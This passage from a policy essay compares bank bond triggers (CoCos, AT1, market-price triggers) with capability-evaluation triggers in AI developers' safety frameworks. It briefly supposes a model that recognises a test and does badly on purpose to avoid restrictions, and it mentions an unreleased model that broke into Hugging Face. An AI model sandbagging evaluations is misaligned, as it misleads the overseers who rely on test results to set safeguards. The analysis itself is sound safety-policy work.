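The United States has tried accounting triggers on a much larger scale, though without bonds. Under a 1991 law, regulators must restrict a bank's activities when its capital falls below certain levels, and may have to close it. The policy, known as prompt corrective action, was meant to make regulators close failing banks while they still had some capital to absorb losses, so that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, would lose little.

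Bank failures in the financial crisis cost the FDIC an average of 12.02% of the failed banks' assets, according to Prescott, who uses FDIC data to September 2011. The average is 23.90% without Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion of assets and cost the FDIC nothing because the agency arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase. The two averages imply that Washington Mutual held about half of the failed banks' assets.

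A loss of nearly a quarter of assets means the typical bank was deeply insolvent when regulators closed it, even though its reported capital had only recently fallen to the levels that forced them to act. Some of the loss probably comes from the closure itself, since a failed bank's assets sell badly, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. Washington Mutual's capital had not fallen to those levels, and the bank still counted as well capitalised when regulators closed it on 25 September 2008 because it was running out of cash.

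These figures are better evidence than Banco Popular's failure because they cover many banks rather than one. The law also required regulators to act on the trigger, so reluctance to act cannot be the whole explanation, and the measurements themselves were late.

### Why Australia is giving up on the bonds

A higher trigger, the obvious fix, may not help enough. When APRA consulted on raising the trigger, many respondents were willing to accept a level of up to 7%. APRA did not think that would make enough difference, and Banco Popular's bond with a 7% trigger suggests that APRA was right.

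It also saw problems with setting the trigger higher. Regulators make banks hold capital buffers above the minimum to draw on in bad times, and banks have recovery plans, such as selling a business or raising equity. A trigger high enough to act early could convert the bonds while a bank was using its buffers and carrying out its plan as intended. The conversion would also suggest to investors that the bank was in trouble while regulators were trying to restore confidence. The alternative was a trigger based on forward-looking measures, which are more subjective.

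AT1 bonds do let a bank skip interest payments, a milder measure that could help sooner. In practice banks keep paying, because missing a payment looks like an admission of trouble and saves relatively little. Credit Suisse kept paying through several loss-making quarters, and Banco Popular paid in April 2017, during the run.

In Australia, ordinary savers also held a material share of the bonds. APRA feared that imposing losses on them in a crisis would spread panic, and that this concern would make the authorities slower to act. It decided to phase the bonds out under rules, now final, that take effect on 1 January 2027, and it expects the last bank AT1 to be gone by 2032. Under its original proposal, large banks would replace AT1 worth 1.5% of risk-weighted assets with 1.25% of Tier 2 and 0.25% of common equity, and smaller banks would use only Tier 2. Tier 2 absorbs losses only when a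 bank fails, so Australia is largely abandoning debt meant to rescue a bank early.

### Europe's two options

The ECB reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Regulators distinguish *going-concern* capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating, from *gone-concern* capital, which absorbs losses once the bank has failed. AT1 counts as going-concern capital, but the ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025) called AT1's ability to absorb losses in a going concern "unclear". It proposed two alternatives without choosing between them.

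The first option is to improve the bonds' features so that they absorb losses sooner and investors know better what to expect. This would comply with the Basel standards, but AT1 would go on serving both purposes. The second is to remove everything except common equity from going-concern capital. Banks could replace AT1 with common equity in full or in part, which would raise their equity requirements. The ECB saw difficult questions about resilience and Basel compliance if banks did not have to replace it in full. The accompanying press release, *Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules* (2025), presents removal as acceptable only if it compromises neither Basel compliance nor the overall level of capital.

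A year later, the milder option has much more support. ING's analysts inferred from remarks by the ECB's vice-president in January 2026 that the ECB's leaders preferred it. In June the European Banking Authority (EBA 2026) recommended no change in the composition of capital, though it mentioned a higher trigger as one possible improvement. It had estimated that removing AT1 would leave 56 banks short of common equity by a total of €20.2 billion, €16.6 billion of it at four very large banks.

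The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (July 2026) lists the measures the Commission plans to propose in the first quarter of 2027, which do not include a change to AT1. Wilkes (2026), in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*, reported in November that the EBA hoped to advise on further revisions before the end of the year. For now, the EU is keeping AT1 bonds with their existing triggers.

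### The case for keeping them

ING grants that abolishing AT1 would simplify the capital rules, but argues that the current rules already leave room for stricter application. It also argues that replacing AT1 with common equity would be expensive, would put European banks at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and might reduce lending. European banks have about €140 billion of AT1 outstanding, and 69 of the 107 banks in ING's sample use it. The EBA adds that the bonds are now a standardised product with a specialised group of investors, and that issuance recovered quickly after the Credit Suisse write-down.

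ING has an interest in this as a bank, but its argument does not depend on the triggers working. Its own analysts describe most of them as "more or less obsolete". The bonds' defenders can point to Banco Popular, where shareholders and junior bondholders took the losses, holders of senior debt lost nothing, and taxpayers did not pay. By that standard, the bonds worked even though no accounting trigger fired.

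This is a persuasive defence of the bonds, but it doesn't justify late triggers in general. A bond that converts too late still pays for part of the damage. But a misuse safeguard introduced too late does nothing about a weapon that someone has already built with an AI model's help, and better security does not bring back stolen weights. A capability trigger is therefore worth having only if it fires early, and on this evidence accounting triggers usually do not.

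### The same fault in AI evaluations

No published work seems to test capability evaluations against the record of accounting triggers, so what follows is reasoning from the two cases. An evaluation result, like a capital ratio, describes one moment. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and a model in training can improve a lot in that time. Developers can shorten the gap between evaluations by testing during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but each round takes staff and computing power away from other work.

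Interpreting the results then takes time. With Astra, at least two weeks passed between when OpenAI paused and when it reached a conclusion. A laboratory study with novices takes much longer, and the developer may have a better model by the time the results are available.

A bigger problem is that honest testers tend to underestimate what a model can do, because they don't fully elicit its abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in a run verified by the test's organiser, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

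Testers also make far fewer attempts than users will. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in a hundred tries. A team that tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who tries 500 times will almost certainly see at least one. This matters most in areas like hacking, where attackers can easily tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't.

A model's practical abilities can keep growing after release. Users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools and share what they learn. If the developer has published the weights, users can also train the model further. An old evaluation is therefore likely to make the model look safer than it is, much as an old capital ratio does for a bank whose loans are going bad. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall published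 weights.

Finally, the test may measure the wrong thing, as the capital ratio did at Washington Mutual. A biology quiz measures knowledge, while the danger may depend on whether the model can help someone recover from a failed experiment. Better tests would reduce that error, but the plan does not cover some dangers. OpenAI's "High" level requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, on the assumption that the threat is a malicious customer. But the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no customers.

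Unlike a bank, which cannot tell its depositors to wait, a developer that discovers a danger late can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. In principle, this makes up for a lack of warning about misuse by customers, but not about theft of the weights or trouble inside the company. Holding a model back is also expensive, and a developer that finds out eight months too late has to choose between an eight-month delay and breaking its commitment. Anthropic has already dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors do. Earlier warning shortens the delay, which makes a developer more likely to keep its commitment.

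### How early must a trigger be?

In a simplified case, we can calculate how much warning a developer needs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80 on some test, scores are rising by 3 points a month, and the developer needs 8 months to test, analyse the results and build safeguards. The score will rise by 24 points in that time, so the developer has to start when the true score is 56.

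It only sees the measured score, however. Let the test have a standard error of 5 points, meaning that results typically miss the true score by about that much in either direction. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a result will be more than 1.645 standard errors too low, or about 8 points, one time in twenty. To be 95% sure of catching a model whose true score is 56, the developer has to allow for that too:

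trigger = 80 − (3 × 8) − (1.645 × 5) ≈ 48

For a danger that begins at 80, a trigger of 75 would give less than two months' warning even with a perfect test, so a trigger of 48 is less overcautious than it looks. The other weaknesses of evaluations are reasons to set it even lower.

| Assumption changed | Trigger needed |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| The developer tests only every 3 months | 39 |
| Tests understate the model's ability by 10 points | 38 |
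| Scores grow by 5 points a month | 32 |
| All three together | 7 |

The second row assumes the worst case, in which the model passes the starting point just after a test and the developer does not notice for another three months. Almost any model would exceed the threshold in the last row, so using it is close to having no trigger.

APRA's objection to high triggers for banks also applies here, because a low score threshold will raise false alarms. A model with a true score of 40 would occasionally measure 48, more than a year before it became dangerous. But a false alarm does less harm in AI than in banking. When a bond converts needlessly, the bondholder loses money for good and the bank frightens its investors. A developer that starts work on security too soon has spent money early on something it will probably need anyway. The case for a wide margin is therefore stronger in AI, provided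 that the trigger first requires the developer to start preparing rather than to halt.

Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was a margin of this sort. The example is open to the same doubt, because it assumes that someone knows where the danger begins, how fast scores will grow and how long the safeguards will take, but developers have to guess at all three. If the danger really begins at 65, developers have less than six months when a model sets off the trigger at a true score of 48, and only three when the test has underrated the model.

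### When scores rise too fast

The growth assumption may be the most fragile. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its puzzles, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), an average gain of nearly 10 points a month.

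If a dangerous ability grew at that pace and became dangerous at 80, a developer that needed eight months would have to start at a score of about 2. Allowing for the same measurement error would lower the trigger to about −6, so no score on the test could give enough warning. A developer that looked at the results in March would have seen a model that could do almost nothing.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous abilities, and it may have been especially likely to show a sudden jump because its designers chose puzzles that models found hard but people did not. Dangerous abilities that depend on many separate skills, or on practical work in a laboratory, could grow more slowly. But a developer would find it hard to be confident of that in advance, and would learn the growth rate only after most of the growth had happened.

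Where growth might be this fast, the remaining option is to have safeguards in place before any test shows they are needed, roughly as Anthropic now does for biological weapons. The banking equivalent is common equity, which absorbs losses without waiting for a trigger. The EBA's €20.2 billion is an estimate of what holding more of it would require of European banks. Permanent protection is expensive in both fields, and in AI it works only for dangers that the developer has anticipated and knows how to guard against.

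## Would a market price make a better trigger?

Another way to deal with late accounting figures is to keep the bond but tie its trigger to the bank's share price. The price is public, the bank does not calculate it, and it reflects losses that investors expect as well as those the bank has recognized.

The best evidence for a market trigger comes from 2008. Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared large banks that failed or needed public help after Lehman's bankruptcy with large banks that did not. *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015) recounts his findings. The two groups had almost the same average capital ratio beforehand, and shortly before Lehman failed, the banks that were about to need help had the higher one. They had fallen far behind the other group in the market value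 of their equity well before then. Although these are averages, and someone choosing a trigger in 2006 would not have known what market level would separate the groups, the capital ratios gave almost no basis for separating them.

Capital ratios are also hard for outsiders to check. According to the Bank of England's *Capital discipline* (2011), a summary of a speech by Haldane, a bank needed about half a dozen calculations to work out its ratio under the first Basel rules, and many millions under the second. Some of the delay is deliberate. Calomiris and Herring, in *Why and How to Design a Contingent Convertible Debt Requirement*, note that neither banks nor regulators like to recognise losses promptly. A bank may lend a struggling borrower the money to keep up its payments, and its supervisor may choose to ignore this. An investor who expects the loan to go bad can sell the bank's shares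 without waiting for the bank or its supervisor to recognise the loss.

Shares are the natural security to watch because they rank below the CoCo. Sundaresan and Wang point out that a CoCo protects the bank's ordinary bonds, so the price of those bonds may hardly move while the CoCo can still absorb the losses. If that price falls sharply, investors must already think conversion will not be enough. In Flannery's 2002 proposal, the trigger price was a fixed percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, divided by its number of shares. At 5%, the CoCo of a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and 50 shares would convert when the share price fell to 1. This trigger is in effect a capital ratio that uses the market value of the bank's equity instead of its book value.

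Haldane wanted banks to issue CoCos with market triggers at several levels, so that they would convert in stages. Euromoney's *Contingent convertibles* describes the banks' response as chilly and says bankers feared the proposal would create volatility. That fear is reasonable, because share prices sometimes fall in a general panic, and a sound bank's bonds might convert after a bad week. Bondholders might also sell the shares short as the trigger approached, which could start a death spiral. Haldane saw some nervousness as useful, since investors close to losing their claims would "sit up and take notice". Using an average price over several weeks would screen out the shortest panics, but the trigger would respond more slowly.

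By 2015 banks had issued more than 300 CoCos, according to Pennacchi and Tchistyi, and none had a market trigger. That was still true when the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* in 2018.

### When the price depends on the trigger

Besides volatility, economists found that a price trigger can be circular. Whether the bond converts depends on the share price, which depends on whether traders expect the bond to convert. Prescott uses a very small example to show that the share price and the conversion outcome may be inconsistent with each other.

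Suppose a bank is worth V, owes a debt of 1 and has one share. The debt converts into *a* new shares if the share price is 1.5 or less. All the traders know V. If the debt doesn't convert, the share is worth V − 1. If it does, the bank owes nothing and its value is split among 1 + *a* shares, so each is worth V ÷ (1 + *a*).

Suppose the debt converts into one share and V is 2.8. If traders expect no conversion, they will pay 1.8 for the share (2.8 − 1). That is above 1.5, so the debt does not convert, as they expected. If they expect conversion, they will pay 1.4 (2.8 ÷ 2), which is below 1.5, so the debt converts, again as expected. The bank is equally healthy in both cases. Economists call a price an *equilibrium* if it makes the expectations behind it come true, so 1.8 and 1.4 are both equilibria.

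Now suppose the debt converts into only half a share and V is 2.4. If traders expect no conversion, they will pay 1.4 a share, which is low enough to trigger conversion. If they expect conversion, they will pay 1.6 (2.4 ÷ 1.5), which is too high to trigger it. Either expectation turns out to be wrong, so there is no equilibrium.

The two formulas give the general conditions. Expecting no conversion is consistent if V − 1 is above 1.5, which means V is above 2.5. Expecting conversion is consistent if V ÷ (1 + *a*) is 1.5 or less, which means V is at most 1.5 × (1 + *a*).

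| New shares for the debt | Conversion is consistent if V is | No conversion is consistent if V is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or less | above 2.5 | Two prices between 2.5 and 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 or less | above 2.5 | Always one price |
| 1/2 | 2.25 or less | above 2.5 | No price between 2.25 and 2.5 |
| None (the bank cancels the debt) | 1.5 or less | above 2.5 | No price between 1.5 and 2.5 |

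The last row extends Prescott's example to write-downs, where the gap is widest because the shareholders gain most.

With two possible prices, traders' expectations can follow any pattern at values between 2.5 and 3. They might expect no conversion at 2.55 and conversion at 2.7, and be right both times. The bond would then convert when the bank is healthier and remain debt when it is weaker.

Few people have proposed market triggers that favour shareholders, but the missing equilibrium still matters because even a conversion that creates many new shares can raise the share price. If a bank will probably be worth less than it owes, its shares are nearly worthless, and a small portion of the bank without the debt may be worth more. Write-downs always favour shareholders, and Pennacchi and Tchistyi cite a sample of CoCos issued from 2009 to 2014 in which 55% had write-down terms.

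A stock exchange would presumably still display some number for a bank whose shares had no equilibrium price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies a closely related case and interprets it as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting because they would lose money at any price.

### Why two-thirds of a share works

At a share price of 1.5, two-thirds of a share is worth 1, the amount the bank owed the bondholder. Conversion at the trigger therefore transfers no value between the bondholder and the shareholders. When V is 2.5, the share is worth 1.5 with or without conversion, so its price doesn't depend on whether traders expect conversion.

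For the same reason, conversion does not hurt the shareholders. They give up shares worth 1 and get rid of a debt of 1. If the bank deteriorates further, they are better off than with an ordinary bond. At a V of 2, for example, their share is worth 1.2 (2 ÷ 1⅔) rather than 1. Flannery and others had hoped that the prospect of dilution would deter shareholders from taking excessive risks, but on these terms it would not.

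Prescott thinks this loss is smaller than it seems. In some models of bank risk, the best way to deter gambling is to take away part of a bank's gains when it does extremely well, because very high returns suggest that it gambled. He values CoCos mainly for restoring a bank's capital. His practical objection is that a real bank's prospects keep changing, so it would be hard to write a contract that gets the number of shares exactly right whenever the trigger might be met.

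A trigger could instead use the combined value of the bank's shares and debt. In the example with two prices, the total is 2.8 either way, because one share at 1.8 plus a debt of 1 is worth the same as two shares at 1.4. But most bank debt trades much less than shares do, and deposits do not trade. The total would also jump at conversion if removing debt made the bank more valuable, and that gain is one of the main reasons for having the bonds.

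### A theorem and its correction

Sundaresan and Wang extended the argument to a bank whose value changes over time, sometimes in sudden jumps, and for which bankruptcy is costly. They concluded that the shares and the CoCo have a single set of prices only if conversion never transfers value, which means that whenever the bond might convert, the new shares must be worth exactly as much as the unconverted bond. If the terms favour bondholders there are several equilibria, and if they favour shareholders there may be none. The uncertainty about prices would start long before the bank got into trouble, because today's share price depends on what might happen at the trigger.

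This seemed to rule out the bond that most supporters of market triggers wanted, because a conversion that punishes shareholders has to transfer value away from them. The paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015, made many policymakers more sceptical of market triggers.

Four years later the same journal published a correction by Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, which identified an error that invalidates the theorem. Their 2015 draft explains the error. The moment of conversion must be the same whether it is calculated from the share price with the CoCo still in place or from the share price after conversion. Sundaresan and Wang inferred that the bond and the new shares must be equal in value at all times, but they only have to be equal at the moment of conversion. The stronger conclusion would follow if the value of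 the bond and the value of the bank moved independently, but both depend on the same assets.

The correction matters because shares trade continuously. In Prescott's example, traders set a price once and can settle on either 1.8 or 1.4. When they trade continuously and the bank's value moves smoothly, they anticipate conversion and lower the share price gradually, until the price just before conversion equals the price just after.

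One of Pennacchi and Tchistyi's examples shows how this leaves a single price. A bank has ordinary debt worth 96, one share, and a CoCo that would be worth 6 if it never converted. The CoCo converts into one new share when the share price falls to 8. After conversion, two shares split the asset value above 96, so each is worth 8 when the assets are worth 112. If nobody expected conversion, the original share would be worth 10 at that point (112 − 96 − 6). But traders know that the shareholders will give up a share worth 8 to cancel a debt worth 6, so the price has already fallen to 8. Conversion at any other asset value would require a predictable jump in the price, which traders would have acted on in advance. Conversion costs the shareholders 2, so a CoCo can impose a loss on them and still have a definite price.

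Part of the original problem remains when the terms favour shareholders. If the bond has a repayment date and the new shares would be worth less than the repayment, there is no equilibrium. Shortly before that date, having to repay would push the share price below the trigger, while conversion would lift it back above, just as in the half-share example. Perpetual bonds, which include all AT1 CoCos, mostly avoid this problem because no large payment ever falls due. They can still lack an equilibrium, but only if the value of the bank's assets is implausibly steady. In one example, asset volatility would have to be below about 0.5% a year. For a bond that the bank cancels completely, the limit was about 1.4%. An estimate for three large American banks was 4%.

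In theory, the case against market triggers is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2015. But the bank in Pennacchi and Tchistyi's model never suffers a sudden loss, and its traders know what it is worth at every moment. Real markets close overnight, and bad news about a bank can arrive all at once. Traders then have to settle on a new price in one step, which is closer to Prescott's example.

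### Regulators who watch the price

A regulator could look at the share price and use its judgement instead of following a fixed rule. Bond and colleagues analyse this case and similar ones, such as a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive.

Suppose a regulator wants to help a bank only if the bank's shares would be worth less than 5 without help, and that help would add 2 to their value. The shares trade at 5.50. They may be worth 5.50 without help, in which case the regulator should do nothing. Or they may be worth 3.50 without help, and traders expect the regulator to step in. The regulator can't tell which is true from the price alone, because the price already includes the effect of any help traders expect. As traders become more confident that the regulator will rescue weak banks, a weak bank's share price gets closer to a healthy bank's.

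The regulator can solve this problem if it has information of its own. If its examiners can estimate the value of the shares with an error of less than 1 in either direction, they can tell 3.50 from 5.50, and the price then gives them the exact figure. In general, the examiners' largest possible error must be less than half the value the intervention adds. If the error is only just small enough, there are also equilibria in which the regulator intervenes too often. If it is larger than 1 in this example, there is no equilibrium.

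Promising to follow a rule that uses only the share price does not solve the problem. The rule would lead to the wrong decision over a range of bank values, which is at least 2 wide in this example. Bond and colleagues conclude that regulators need good information of their own to make use of market prices, even though the traders in their model know the bank's value perfectly.

Traders may also have less reason to gather information. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) argues that speculators may trade less on what they know if the government acts on the price. Someone who discovers that a bank is weak and bets against it will gain little if the bet prompts a rescue.

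### Adding a prediction market

One proposed solution is a *prediction market*, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract's price, as a share of that sum, is roughly the probability that traders give to the event. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi about whether there would be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. A "yes" traded at 91 cents, implying a probability of about 91%, and would earn the buyer 9 cents if it proved right.

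Bond and colleagues suggest a ticket that pays 1 if the regulator intervenes. If the share price is 5.50 and the ticket costs nearly 1, the shares must be worth about 3.50 without help. If the ticket costs almost nothing, they are worth 5.50. In the model, the regulator can then always make the right decision, even if its own information is poor. The ticket requires an intervention that outsiders can observe and verify, which would exclude a private conversation with the bank's management.

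Prescott shows that a bond contract could use the ticket without a regulator. In the half-share example, the debt would also convert at share prices between 1.5 and about 1.67 if the ticket traded at 1. A bank worth 2.4 would then have one consistent share price, 1.6, at which traders expect the debt to convert and it does.

The version for the one-share bond is odder, because at share prices between 1.25 and 1.5 the debt converts only if traders are betting that it will not. When V is 2.8, this rules out a price of 1.4, since traders who expected conversion would prevent it by betting on it. The rule works in theory but would be hard to explain to an investor.

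### The laboratory markets

No bank has issued a CoCo with a market trigger, so the direct evidence comes from experiments. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested the theory in 34 sessions with 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University.

Each session had ten traders, who began every round with two units of an asset and some money. A unit was worth between $2 and $8 in laboratory dollars, and the value changed from round to round. A unit was worth 60 cents less to four of the traders than to the other six, which gave them a reason to sell, but nobody knew which group they were in. Trading lasted 110 seconds. Conversion then raised the value of every unit by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. The right decision was to convert if a unit was worth less than $5 beforehand.

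In some sessions the asset converted automatically if the median price was below $5. In others, three more students acted as regulators and decided whether to convert it. They saw the median price but not the asset's value, and earned $10 for a correct decision. Each decided separately, and one decision, picked at random, took effect. The students also traded some rounds in which the asset could not convert, and the average gap between its price and its value in those rounds was between 14 and 28 cents. The market worked well in those rounds, so the mistakes in the others probably came from the trigger.

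The table shows how often the decision was wrong when the asset's value was close to $5.

| Effect of conversion | Value before conversion | Automatic trigger | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2 | $4.40–4.99 | 58% | 34% |
| Adds $2 | $5.00–5.59 | about 8% | 50% |
| Removes $2 | $5.00–5.59 | 67% | 45% |

At its worst, the automatic trigger was wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Over wider ranges it did better, but still poorly. *Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers* (Prescott and Price, 2012) reports an average error rate for the automatic trigger of 38% between $3 and $5 when conversion added value, and 33% between $5 and $7 when it removed value. Further from the threshold, both the automatic trigger and the regulators did quite well, although the regulators made mistakes over a wider range of values.

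Some sessions with regulators also had a prediction market, with tickets that paid $1 if the asset converted. When conversion added value, the tickets cost 77 cents or more on average for assets worth less than $5, and 14 cents or less for those worth at least $5.60. The regulators made fewer mistakes in most of these cases than they did without the market. But they had made the most mistakes on assets worth between $5.00 and $5.59, and there the market didn't help. The average ticket in that range cost 52 cents, which meant the traders were unsure too. When conversion removed value, the average in that range was 62 cents, which pointed to the wrong decision.

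Davis and Prescott (2017) ran a second experiment, with another 234 students. Regulators made fewer errors than the automatic trigger when conversion hurt the existing shareholders, and more when it benefited them. In one version, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew it, which caused frequent errors when the regulators did not. Regulators who could pay to wait for better information did so too often.

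The students were playing for about $14 to $32 each, and professional traders might have done better. The design also favours the pessimists, because a single median price settled each round. This resembles Prescott's example more than the continuous trading in Pennacchi and Tchistyi's model, so the experiments do not refute the correction. Mistakes close to the threshold may also do the least harm. Converting the bonds of a bank worth 5.20 when the threshold is 5.00 does limited harm, since whoever set the threshold could as easily have chosen 5.20.

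### Scores, forecasts and premiums

Unlike a market price, an evaluation score does not depend on anyone predicting how the developer will respond. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, it scores 60% whether the developer plans to add safeguards or do nothing. By this reasoning, the pricing problem does not carry over to commitments that depend on test results. The exception would be a model that recognised the test and did badly on purpose to avoid restrictions, because it would be anticipating the response much as a trader does.

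The same independence is part of why scores give little warning, since they don't reflect what people expect from the next model. A developer or government that wanted earlier warning might use a more forward-looking measure, such as a forecast, an insurance premium or the company's valuation, but that could bring the problem back.

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a prediction market gives a 10% or higher chance that someone will use its model in a major cyberattack within a year. The true chance is 15% without the safeguards and 4% with them. Traders who expect the safeguards will price the risk at 4%, which is too low to trigger them. Traders who expect no safeguards will price it at 15%, which triggers them. No forecast is consistent with the promise, just as no share price was consistent with the half-share bond. Safeguards that only cut the risk to 12% would avoid the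 problem, because traders could expect them, price the risk at 12% and be right. The trigger fails only when the safeguards would bring the risk below 10%.

An insurance premium has the same fault if the insurer assumes that the developer will keep its promise. The developer could ask for two quotes, one with the safeguards and one without, and tie its commitment to the second. Traders in a prediction market could also bet on how likely an attack would be without the safeguards, with everyone's money returned if the developer adds them. But people have little reason to research a bet that will probably be cancelled, and an insurer has little reason to take care over a quote that nobody will accept. The prices could also be misleading. If a developer would omit the safeguards only after private tests had reassured it, traders would reasonably estimate a low risk without them, even for a model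 that looked dangerous.

If the trigger is a company's valuation, the more likely problem is that two different prices could each be correct. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its market value falls to $400 billion, on the theory that investors will notice trouble before the company admits it. The company is worth $430 billion if it carries on, and a pause would cost it $60 billion. Investors who expect no pause will value it at $430 billion, which is above the trigger, while those who expect one will value it at $370 billion, which is below it. Either expectation would prove correct if it set the price, so a rumour could be enough to cause the pause. Continuous trading might remove the lower price, as it does for some CoCos, but news about AI models often comes suddenly. Valuation is also a poor measure of danger, because a model with alarming abilities may be very profitable.

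A milder form of the problem can arise without a market. If a developer uses a risk threshold, of the kind Koessler and colleagues discuss, to decide when safeguards are required, it may estimate the risk as if those safeguards were already in place. The estimate is then low, and the safeguards look unnecessary. The developer can avoid this by estimating the risk without them, much as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed.

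A government that used forecasts to decide when to intervene would have the same problem as the bank regulator looking at a price of 5.50. A low forecast could mean that a model was harmless, or that traders trusted the government to deal with it. By Bond and colleagues' reasoning, the government would need its own evaluators to tell which.

Forecasts of test results would be safer triggers than forecasts of harm. The chance that a developer's next model will score above 80 on some test does not depend on how well the company guards the weights or screens its customers. If the developer committed to start preparing safeguards when that forecast rose, it could start before the test was run, and its preparations would not lower the forecast. A commitment to stop training would lower it, because traders who expected the developer to stop would no longer expect the high score.

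## Who can move the measurement or the threshold?

A trigger based on a bank's reported ratio or a developer's test results avoids the circular pricing of a market trigger, but it relies on figures from the party it is supposed to restrain. When that party is close to the trigger, it can change its real condition, the figure it reports, or the rule.

The bank with common equity of 50 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 has a CET1 ratio of 5.0%, just below a trigger of 5.125%. If it had raised 2 by selling new shares in time, its ratio would have been 5.2% and it would have been slightly safer. It could also have reported 5.2% by delaying recognition of a loss of 2, or about 5.15% by using a risk model that valued its risk-weighted assets at 970, but neither would have made it safer. Or it could have asked its investors to accept a lower trigger. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model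 without the data that teaches a dangerous skill, run a weaker test, or rewrite its safety framework.

The threat of dilution is meant to push banks to improve their actual financial condition. But raising equity is expensive, and this bank would stay above the trigger if it lowered its reported risk-weighted assets by only 2.5%.

### How a bank can move its ratio

Under the first Basel rules, regulators set the risk weights. A mortgage counted for 50% of its value and a personal loan for 100%. The second set, published in 2004, let banks estimate some of the inputs themselves, with their regulator's approval. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default. A formula turns the estimates into a risk weight. If a bank lowers its estimate of a company's default probability from 2% to 1%, it needs less capital for the same loan.

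Banks can also delay recognising losses, sometimes legally. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds banks already owned lost value because new bonds paid more. A bank that classifies a bond as held to maturity can ignore later falls in its market price. If the price then drops from 100 to 85, the bank is 15 poorer but reports the same equity. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) found that American banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities, which softened the effect of rising rates on their reported capital.

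Timing matters because outsiders see a bank's accounts only for certain dates. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes how Lehman Brothers exploited this before its bankruptcy. Lehman often borrowed cash for a few days by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back, an arrangement called a repo. Banks normally record a repo as a loan and keep the securities on their balance sheets. In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and treated the larger margin as grounds for recording a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts looked smaller. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money to buy the securities back.

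Suppose a firm has assets of 180 and equity of 10, so its assets are 18 times its equity. If it moves 20 of the assets off its balance sheet on the reporting date, it can report a multiple of 16. When the assets return a week later, the multiple is 18 again. Lehman had moved $50.4 billion this way at the end of May 2008. The net leverage it reported, its version of this multiple, was 12.1 instead of 13.9. Its auditor usually considered a change of 0.1 material.

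These deals cost Lehman more than ordinary repos, and Valukas found no business purpose for them other than improving the reported figures. Lehman's investors, regulators and board did not know about them. Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had broken the accounting standard, but he concluded that a court would have enough evidence to find its reports materially misleading.

The same trick would probably have raised a CET1 ratio less, because Lehman used liquid securities, which tend to have low risk weights, after it could not find anyone to take its hard-to-sell assets. But a bank that calculates any ratio only at the end of a quarter has a reason to make it look good on that day. Investors do pay attention to accounting reports. *Accounting Noise and the Pricing of CoCos* (Derksen, Spreij and van Wijnbergen, 2022) shows that the prices of Deutsche Bank and UBS CoCos tended to be most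 volatile around the dates when these reports came out.

### Evidence that banks understate their risks

A bank's low estimate of its risk may be honest, since the bank may have safer assets or a better model than its competitors. Economists have looked for dishonesty by comparing banks' estimates with later losses, other banks' estimates, and the same banks' figures under the older rules.

The comparison with later losses uses *value at risk*, the amount that a bank expects its trading losses to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger amount, but its losses should not exceed that amount more often. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. Accurate models would have produced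 about 0.63 breaches per bank each quarter, and the average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them.

Begley and colleagues tested whether weak banks simply had worse models during the financial crisis. They used a rule under which a bank faces more scrutiny and higher capital requirements after its fifth breach in a year. Banks just over that threshold had less to lose from another breach, and they had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. The quality of a risk model seems unlikely to change so sharply between the fourth breach and the fifth, though a fifth breach may itself be a sign of a worse model.

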